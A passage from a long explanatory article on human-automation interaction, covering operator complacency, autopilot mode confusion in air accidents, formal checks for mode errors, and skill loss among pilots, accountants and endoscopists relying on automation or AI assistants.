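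Papadimitriou and colleagues list both this crash and the Royal Majesty as accidents linked to a loss of situation awareness through misunderstanding or excessive trust. Excessive trust fits the ship much better than the aircraft. The ship's automation failed almost silently, and the crew had more than a day to notice. The A330's pilots could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had only a few minutes to understand an unfamiliar situation at night. They may also have had too little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

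Neither accident matches the third pattern that Rudisill describes in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, in which automation quietly compensates for a growing problem until it reaches its limits and the operator has to take over at the worst possible moment. This happened with the China Airlines autopilot off San Francisco. The A330, by contrast, was still flying normally when its autopilot disconnected, and the crew could have kept it level by holding roughly the same pitch and thrust. Takeovers can therefore fail even when the warning is clear and the task is manageable.

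### Remedies with some evidence

Experiencing failures during training seems to help more than hearing about them. In the earlier Berlin studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them enough. This is consistent with the conclusion that simple practice does not solve the problem, since practice with an aid that always works teaches people that they don't need to check. In the takeover studies, drivers also responded faster after they had been through one takeover.

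Such training reduced poor checking but did not eliminate it, and its effect may fade as the operator returns to months without a failure. It may also teach people to look only for the failure they have seen. A crew that has practised with a blank GPS screen might not notice two extra letters on a working one. Even training with varied failures cannot include one that nobody has foreseen.

Returning the task to the operator from time to time is another remedy with experimental support. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy used the same kind of flight simulation as in the 1993 experiment, but gave some people ten minutes of manual control over the gauges midway through. Those people were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. The operator loses the benefits of automation during the manual period, so this remedy suits tasks that a person can do safely by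 hand.

Cars increasingly monitor the driver's attention, using cameras that track the eyes or sensors that detect hands on the wheel, and remind drivers who seem distracted. Trent Victor and colleagues studied the limits of this approach on a test track in 2018. Drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. At the end of the drive, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary object in the lane, which the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 28% crashed, although they were looking at the object and many had their hands on the wheel. They had seen it in time to steer or brake, but had expected the car to avoid it.

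## Losing track of what mode the machine is in

The drivers who crashed on the test track were wrong about what the automation would do. An operator who knows what each mode of a machine does can still be wrong about which one is active.

People can be wrong about which mode a machine is in or about what that mode does, and caps lock allows both mistakes. Someone might type a password in capitals because they think caps lock is off. Someone else might know it is on but expect the 1 key to produce an exclamation mark, when on most keyboards caps lock affects only letters. A light on the key would help the first person but not the second.

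Either mistake can lead to an automation surprise, in which a system does not behave as its operator expects. Most research on these surprises concerns airliners.

### The autopilot and its modes

Airline pilots do much of their flying by giving instructions to several connected devices:

- The **flight management computer** stores the planned route, with altitudes and speeds along the way. Pilots type these in on a keyboard with a small screen, which can show many different pages.
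- The **mode control panel** has knobs and buttons for single instructions, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent.
- The **autopilot** steers the aircraft, following either the stored route or the panel.
- The **autothrottle** moves the levers that control engine thrust.
- The **mode display** is a set of short labels on each pilot's main flight display. It shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning that they will start when some condition is met.

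Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude on the Boeing 737-300. The choice is useful because a method that suits a quiet cruise may take too long near an airport. But pilots have to learn what each mode does, when to use it and how to get out of it.

Errors can arise when a control's effect depends on the mode. In 1994 the crew of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally activated the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from the runway. They pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. According to Rudisill, they may have believed that this had disconnected the autopilot, as it would have in other circumstances. But pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode near the ground, and the autopilot kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled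 and crashed.

In the Indian Airlines A320 that crashed at Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target also activated a descent mode that left the engines idling. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to its target and therefore did not expect the mode to change. The crew did not discover the mode change until ten seconds before impact.

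Modes can also change when nobody has touched a control. An autopilot that reaches its target altitude switches from climbing to holding altitude, which is what pilots want. But at Toulouse in 1994, during a simulated engine failure on take-off, the autopilot of an A330 switched by itself to a mode with no limit on how far it could raise the nose. The aircraft pitched up to 32 degrees and stalled before the crew could recover. Billings wanted automation to be predictable, but these changes are hard to predict without knowing all the conditions that trigger them.

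Weak feedback makes both problems worse. Often the only sign of a mode change is a few different letters on the mode display. The autopilot's current target may be shown on the panel or on a page of the computer that nobody has open.

### What pilots reported, and what they could predict

Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the automation had surprised them and modes they did not understand. They got 135 replies, which included 28 reports of mode changes the pilots had not commanded and 38 reports about the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that follows the stored climb and descent.

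In one of these cases, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew worked out the cause and started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

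With 15% of pilots replying, the survey shows what kinds of surprises happen but not how common they are, since pilots who had been surprised had more reason to answer. Sarter and Woods therefore used the reports to design a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it, of whom 14 had an average of about 1,000 hours in this type of cockpit and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse on unusual situations:

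- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** At this speed, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one did not know what it was for.
- **Predicting the mode display during take-off.** Five pilots named both of the important labels, and three named neither.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** Air traffic control might order a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the mode, and seven more suggested both methods that worked and methods that did not.
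- **Noticing a lost signal.** The radio signal that guides the descent to the runway failed, and its indicator vanished from the display that the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to notice.

The abandoned take-off showed that pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle works. Other errors look more like a mistaken belief about which mode was active. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it.

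Sarter and Woods chose these situations because other pilots had found them difficult, so the results overstate how often pilots lose track of the mode on a normal flight. Pilots also described some tasks instead of performing them. Two said they would hold the thrust levers back by force during the abandoned take-off, which might have worked. But despite their experience, the pilots clearly had gaps in their knowledge, and some had been unaware of them. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Pilots can go for years without discovering such gaps, because they can stick to a few familiar modes and the situations that would expose the gaps are rare.

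### Where pilots look

A pilot who cannot recite the labels in advance might still read them when they appear. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this by tracking pilots' eyes in a study published in 2007.

Mumaw, then at Boeing, described the experiment in *What's it doing now?* (2000). Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Air traffic control changed their runway, altitude and speed, which forced them to change modes. The experimenters also made three artificial changes to the mode display to see whether the pilots would notice. Afterwards the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

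The pilots looked at basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Eye tracking alone could not have shown this last problem because, as Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. A pilot who sees the altitude stop changing may not need a label to know that the aircraft has levelled off. Looking mainly at speed and altitude is therefore usually sensible, but it reveals a wrong mode only after the aircraft has started doing the wrong thing.

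### Strasbourg and San Francisco

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Its pilots set the descent with one knob, and a separate button determined whether the number was an angle or a rate. The panel showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as −33. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is about 820 feet per minute. The aircraft descended four times as fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

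The official French commission of inquiry could not establish for certain why the aircraft had descended so fast, though people often cite this crash as a proven case of mode confusion. It thought it fairly likely that the crew had either set the wrong number or confused the two modes because they had forgotten to press the button or had not pressed it properly. It considered a fault in the panel very unlikely.

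The commission also asked why nobody corrected the descent. The crew had changed their approach plan late and had to align the aircraft, prepare it for landing and start down all at once. They did not notice the rate of descent, although their instruments showed it. Rudisill mentions an apparently similar mistake on an approach to San Diego in 1990, when a ground proximity warning system alerted the pilots in time. The Air Inter aircraft had no such system. The manufacturer later redesigned the panel.

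If the crew did confuse the modes at Strasbourg, they had a wrong belief about which one was active. The crew of Asiana flight 214 also had a wrong model of what a mode would do. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco, in good weather. The NTSB's report on the accident describes how they lost automatic control of their speed:

1. The pilot at the controls selected a mode called flight level change, which flies to the altitude set on the panel.
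2. That altitude was 3,000 feet, for use if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below it, so the autopilot began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. In this mode, pulling the levers back made the autothrottle switch to HOLD. It was still on, but it no longer controlled the speed.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. With the engines idling, the speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137. The crew tried to climb away too late, and the aircraft struck a seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers.

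The NTSB found that the pilot at the controls did not properly understand how the autothrottle worked in this mode and had expected it to keep the speed from falling too low. Reading the label might not have corrected that belief, because HOLD means that the levers stay where they are, but a pilot could easily take it to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed. A similar label appears during take-off in the 737-300, and only eight of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots had expected to see it.

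The NTSB's statement of probable cause also includes the crew's handling of the descent, their failure to monitor the airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It lists as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and how poorly Boeing's documents and the airline's training described it. As at Strasbourg, the crew could have discovered the problem from a basic instrument. Monitoring therefore failed in both accidents, though only the San Francisco accident clearly involved a misunderstood mode.

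### Searching for disagreements by computer

One way to find such traps before anyone flies the aircraft is to describe how the machine works and how a pilot thinks it works, then have a computer search for situations in which the two descriptions disagree. Each description is a state machine, a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, give an example with four states. A pilot can tell the autopilot to climb at a certain rate and can arm a function called altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop at a chosen altitude. When the aircraft gets near that altitude, the autopilot enters a separate state in which it levels off smoothly. A pilot has no obvious need to know about this extra state, so a plausible mental model has only three:

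| State of the autopilot | Matching state in the pilot's model |
|---|---|
| Climbing, capture not armed | Climbing without a limit |
| Climbing, capture armed | Climbing to the chosen altitude |
| Levelling off | Climbing to the chosen altitude |
| Holding altitude | Holding altitude |

A simpler model is not necessarily a wrong one. It works as long as every event leads to a pair of states in the same row. The computer starts from one matching pair, applies every possible event to both descriptions, and checks each new pair. It then does the same from every new pair until it finds a mismatch or has nothing left to try. This sequence produces a mismatch:

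| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, capture not armed | Climbing without a limit | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing, capture armed | Climbing to the chosen altitude | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Levelling off | Climbing to the chosen altitude | Yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | Climbing, capture not armed | Climbing to the chosen altitude | No |

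The autopilot disarms the altitude capture when it starts to level off, because the levelling-off state replaces it. If the pilot then changes the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves that state and no longer has an altitude limit. The same action a few seconds earlier would have changed only the rate of climb.

This had already happened to a crew in a NASA simulator study. They were climbing to 5,000 feet, and the captain increased the rate of climb a tenth of a second after the autopilot began to level off. As they passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." They levelled off about 500 feet too high. The captain was also wrong about the cause, because the altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself.

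In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) ran the search on a computer, which found the sequence in about a quarter of a second. The search was more valuable for testing repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same problem by examining the autopilot by hand, using Leveson's list of about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, such as mode changes the operator did not command. As a repair, they suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude.

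After Rushby added this repair, the computer found that a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its current altitude for a while would now disarm the capture without expecting to. Rushby changed that rule, and the computer then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would still level off. The two descriptions agreed in every state the computer could reach only after a third change.

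Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flipped the pilot's memory of whether the capture was armed. This produced many mismatches. When the model also included a light showing whether the capture was armed, and a pilot who checked it before every action, there were no longer any mismatches just after the pilot's actions, which is when they mattered. But the eye-tracking study found that real pilots often don't check.

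Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a related method in 2002 that puts more emphasis on the display. It checks whether an operator with a given mental model, who sees only the display, can always tell which kind of state the machine is in and what it could do next. If two states look the same on the display but the same button does different things in each, even an attentive operator cannot tell what the button will do.

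These methods can search every combination of events, while test pilots can fly only a few. But they find disagreements only with a mental model that someone has written down. To catch the trap in the Boeing 777, an analyst would have had to think of a pilot who believes that the autothrottle always protects the speed. Rushby points out that the method also does not account for pilots who are overloaded or fail to recall the right model, and it does not estimate how likely any sequence is. Rushby also did not know how accurately the example represented the real autopilot. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combine the exhaustive search with simulations of how a situation develops over time.

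### Remedies and how they did in tests

Sarter and Woods's most direct advice is to have fewer and simpler modes. They admit this is hard to follow, because different customers want different functions and each mode may be the most efficient in some circumstances.

Where designers need to keep a mode, they can make it harder to forget by having people hold down a control while it is active. People forget caps lock more easily than the shift key, because they have to hold shift down. In 1992 Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton found that people using a text editor made fewer mode errors when they held down a foot pedal to keep a mode active than when the screen changed colour to show the mode. Holding down a control works for a few seconds of typing, but it isn't practical for a pilot who needs a mode to stay active for hours.

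Vibration may be a more practical way to signal mode changes. Sarter and Woods had suggested using sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are already busy. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Sarter had flight instructors fly a simulator in which modes sometimes changed without a command. Those who felt a vibration at each change detected more changes and responded faster than those who had only the visual display. The vibration did not interfere with their other tasks. However, the pilots could tell from it only that something had changed, not what the aircraft would do as a result.

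In the late 1990s, NASA researchers tried to supply that information with a display that described what the aircraft was doing, such as descending to a certain altitude, instead of naming the control mode. They tested it with airline pilots who flew a complete flight in a simulator. Pilots with special training in the logic of climbs and descents performed better than those without it, and pilots with both the training and the new display performed best. No group had the display without the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the display would have helped pilots who still misunderstood the logic.

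Some airlines require pilots to call out each change on the mode display so that both know about it. But a pilot must first notice the change. In 2006, Swedish researchers tracked the eyes of airline crews in a simulator and found that the crews relied little on the mode display and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. Calling out a change also doesn't show that either pilot understands the label. At San Francisco, someone could have read out "hold" without correcting the false belief about the speed.

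Boeing's short-term answer was training, because airliners stay in service for decades and a new cockpit design takes a long time to reach most of the fleet. Mumaw thought existing courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but too little about why it behaves as it does and when to use each mode. Such training addresses wrong mental models, but it does less for a pilot who understands every mode and has forgotten to press a button.

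### Drivers and their assistance systems

Car drivers now face similar problems, usually with much less training. A partly automated car may stop steering when the lane markings fade but keep controlling its speed. The driver feels the car still keeping its distance from the car ahead, and the only sign that it has stopped steering may be a small symbol turning from green to grey.

In 2020 Kyle Wilson and colleagues reported cases of mode confusion among people driving a partly automated car on real roads. A year later, Fjollë Novakazi and colleagues published interviews with 20 people who had each experienced two levels of automation on the road. The participants talked about the traffic and type of road, what the car could do, and how much attention and control it left to them, rather than describing the systems in terms of levels. Drivers who see a label for the active level may therefore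 still not know what they need to, such as whether they can take their eyes off the road.

Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested how well people understand the symbols on a car's instrument panel. In a study published in 2020, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with automatic steering and speed control. Half of them first received a short explanation of the symbols.

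Most people who weren't given the explanation struggled to tell when the automatic steering was inactive. Many of those who were given it could tell, but often could not say why the steering had stopped. Both groups also had trouble understanding why the car sometimes failed to register a vehicle ahead that was still beyond the range of its sensors. Participants were watching a video with nothing else to do, so drivers in real traffic may well miss more.

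## What happens to skills that are no longer practised

An operator who notices a failure and knows which mode the machine is in must still be able to do the task by hand. Bainbridge's irony was that automation takes away the practice this requires. Researchers often call the result deskilling, but the word covers three different effects. Drivers who use satellite navigation in a city could show any of them:

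- A driver who once knew the streets and has forgotten them has lost a skill.
- A driver who has followed the screen since the first day never acquired it.
- A driver whose screen goes blank may miss a few turnings while waiting for instructions, then find the way without trouble. This driver still has the skill, and only performs worse for a while.

A driver who has lost a skill needs a refresher, one who never learned it needs teaching from the beginning, and one whose performance has dipped temporarily needs time to adjust. Each case also requires different evidence. Researchers can show a loss by testing the same people before and after a period of using an automated aid. To show that people never acquired a skill, they need to compare them with others who learned without the aid. To tell a lasting loss from a temporary dip, they must test people again some time after they stop using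 the aid.

### Which skills fade first

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. People who had learned well could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

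Feedback is one likely reason that manual flying skills fade more slowly than memory for procedures. A pilot can see an aircraft drifting off course and correct it moment by moment, but finishing one step of a procedure often gives no hint of the next. Skill at diagnosing failures should fade even faster, because failures are rare and each can look different.

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using, and found that physical skills declined less than mental ones. After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than before the break. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people had done originally.

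Automation rarely stops practice completely. Airline pilots may switch the autopilot off now and then, and their procedures tell them to check the flight computer's work. Casner and colleagues therefore expected hand-flying skills to survive well, but expected navigation and diagnosis skills to survive only if pilots actually followed what the computer was doing.

### Airline pilots without the autopilot

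How accurately pilots fly by hand seems to depend more on their recent flying experience than on how long they have been flying. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports the research behind *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010). In that research, sixty-six Boeing 737 pilots flew a difficult approach in a simulator, with one engine shut down, a shifting crosswind and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing.

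Examiners judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were weaker but tolerable. Total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month tended to keep a steadier speed on the approach (r = −.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed).

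Ebbatson examined 74 measures, so about four would have looked significant by chance. The result for speed is strong enough to hold up despite this. The broader contrast between recent and long-term practice is less certain, because the p values match one-tailed tests for recent practice but stricter two-tailed tests for long-term practice. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often.

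Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly avoided the problem of pilots choosing how much to practise by comparing pilots whose routes gave them different amounts of practice. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots two to four. All flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind, without an autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, although long-haul captains had more than four times as many flying hours as short-haul first officers.

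The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340, which could explain some of the gap. But Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, point out that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike. In their analysis of how pilots dealt with sideways errors, long-haul pilots flew a smooth path slightly off the line in 47% of the stretches analysed, compared with 35% for short-haul pilots, who corrected more often.

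Casner and colleagues tested the thinking as well as the steering of 16 Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Most could still steer the aircraft well enough. During the simulated arrival, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes when flying by hand and 2% with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

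When the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three went below the minimum permitted altitude. They had lost track of where they were or what came next, but still knew how to work the older radio equipment, which nearly all had tuned correctly.

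The experimenters then made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, as happened to the crew of Air France 447, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

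Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56). The researchers suggest that these pilots habitually let the computer navigate without following along, and so lost the skill. But the wandering and the errors occurred in the same session, so some pilots may instead have been distracted that day.

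The results on steering differ partly because the experiments used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted altitude errors only when they exceeded 300 feet and speed errors only when they exceeded 10 knots, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within Casner's limits. Casner and colleagues also tested only 16 pilots, too few to reveal a modest decline. But the loss is not always trivial. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline licence.

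Pilots who stop practising probably steer more roughly, while their navigation and diagnosis fail more seriously. But none of these researchers had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of the errors may reflect things the pilots had never done well.

### Accountants without their software

Outside the simulator, organisations rarely remove an automated system that works, so researchers have few chances to see what people can do without it. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services company whose managers decided to stop using software that seemed to work well. The software handled the accounts for fixed assets, which are long-lasting property such as buildings and machines.

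In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila says the accountants could not complete the task without the software, and that this caused major problems for clients. Nobody had needed the missing skills while the software was running, so the loss had stayed hidden.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains such losses as a gradual process. As people rely more on a system, they pay less attention to what it is doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking its output. Their skills then erode, and they and their managers may not notice. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a case study of accountants, which cannot show how common the problem is. It is also hard to tell how much the accountants had forgotten and how much newer staff had never learned.

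### Endoscopists and AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they inspect the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of these examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the screen. Each endoscopist had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its arrival with those from the three months after.

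The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and several other things changed that winter:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.
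- The median age of the patients fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but their adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over.
- The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. This could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period precedes a return to normal.

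Another doubt comes from the examinations with AI, where the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%. This was lower than the unaided rate before the system was introduced, though not significantly so. If AI helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had become less careful even with the AI on.

If AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have changed the endoscopists' habits than to have made them forget how to find adenomas. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. But they may have got used to waiting for the system to mark polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

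In a letter to the same journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

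A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. They measured how often endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
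|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a possible fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced endoscopists were also gaining practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

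The trial does not directly contradict the Polish result, because it tested people after the AI had been permanently removed, while the Polish study tested them on days without AI when they still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary and would disappear once AI was removed. A temporary drop would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill.

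### Learning with an AI assistant

The Polish endoscopists had learned their job long before they had AI. People who learn with an assistant from the beginning may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, tested this in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026).

In one study, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, wrote two short programs with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

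Quiz scores varied with how the engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked about concepts, requested explanations along with the code or questioned the assistant about its code afterwards averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had two to seven people each. The engineers also chose their own approach, so more curious engineers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what either group would remember a month later.

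Guided assistants seem to do less harm. In a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two AI tools for practising mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. Students whose tool gave teacher-written hints without giving away the answers did about as well on the exam as those without AI. They had done far better than that group during practice, so their practice results did not mean they had learned more.

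Some learning with AI does last, at least for a short time. In a 2025 study by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, people who had practised writing job application letters with AI wrote better letters the next day, without AI, than people who had practised alone. Just seeing an example written by AI helped about as much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six people.

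These findings are compatible if learning depends on whether learners still do the thinking they need to practise. Marking a polyp on the screen shows a trainee what to look for, as a teacher might by pointing to it. A finished program can work even if the learner has never read it, so the learner can skip that thinking.

### Keeping skills in practice

US aviation authorities have mainly responded to fading skills by encouraging practice. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, for example when workload is low. Since 2019, US regulations have also required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres in a simulator, including hand-flown arrivals and flying without reliable airspeed. Further guidance in 2022 covered manual flying together with monitoring and the use of automation.

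Pilots may still avoid flying by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes this to restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. Long-haul pilots also have few landings to practise on, so Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting them fly short-haul routes as well.

Hand flying by itself mostly exercises manual control, the skill that lasts best without practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested sometimes flew by hand, but with the flight director on, which showed them how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer. Pilots could practise the thinking while still using the automation, for example by working out when to begin the descent before looking at the computer's answer.

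Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in the air, but the choice of failures matters. Pilots who had practised recognising puzzling instrument readings did no better in the 747 experiment than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may have pilots practise only a few familiar failures.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Separate records would at least reveal a decline. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI almost half of the time, so if AI did cause the drop, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Unaided practice might help more if doctors then learned what they had missed.

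Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective ones least.

However, people who rely less on an aid do not necessarily keep or gain a skill. In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina had people make decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. People who decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but showed no measurable learning. People who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer themselves, also made better decisions, and they did learn. Deciding first may therefore do too little to maintain skills if people can replace their answer with the machine's.

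### Which skills can people let go?

Practice takes time, and not every skill is worth keeping. Few people regret being unable to calculate square roots by hand. A commentator in The Hospitalist argues that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways and that society has mostly benefited. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre describes one side of the argument about lost skills in colonoscopy as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

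Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, agrees that organisations must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. The danger comes when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to respond if the automation fails. Whether a skill can safely be let go therefore depends on whether anyone must ever take over, and how quickly. If an AI system breaks down before a routine colonoscopy, the hospital can usually postpone the examination, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to land without it.

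Taking over also includes correcting a machine that is still running. An endoscopist using AI has to notice the polyps it fails to mark, so the job still requires unaided detection. If that skill declines, the doctor and the AI together may find fewer polyps than expected. The argument that unaided skill doesn't matter works only if the two together do better than the doctor did before AI. The Polish figures, 28.4% before AI and 25.3% with it, do not show this.

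Even where someone must be able to take over, the time spent on practice matters. Suppose each operator needs 20 hours of practice a year to keep a skill and will use it once in 50 years. That is 1,000 hours of practice for each use, which would be reasonable for preventing a nuclear accident but not for keeping an office printer running. If the problem can wait a few hours, an organisation can have a small group of specialists keep up the skill instead of everyone.

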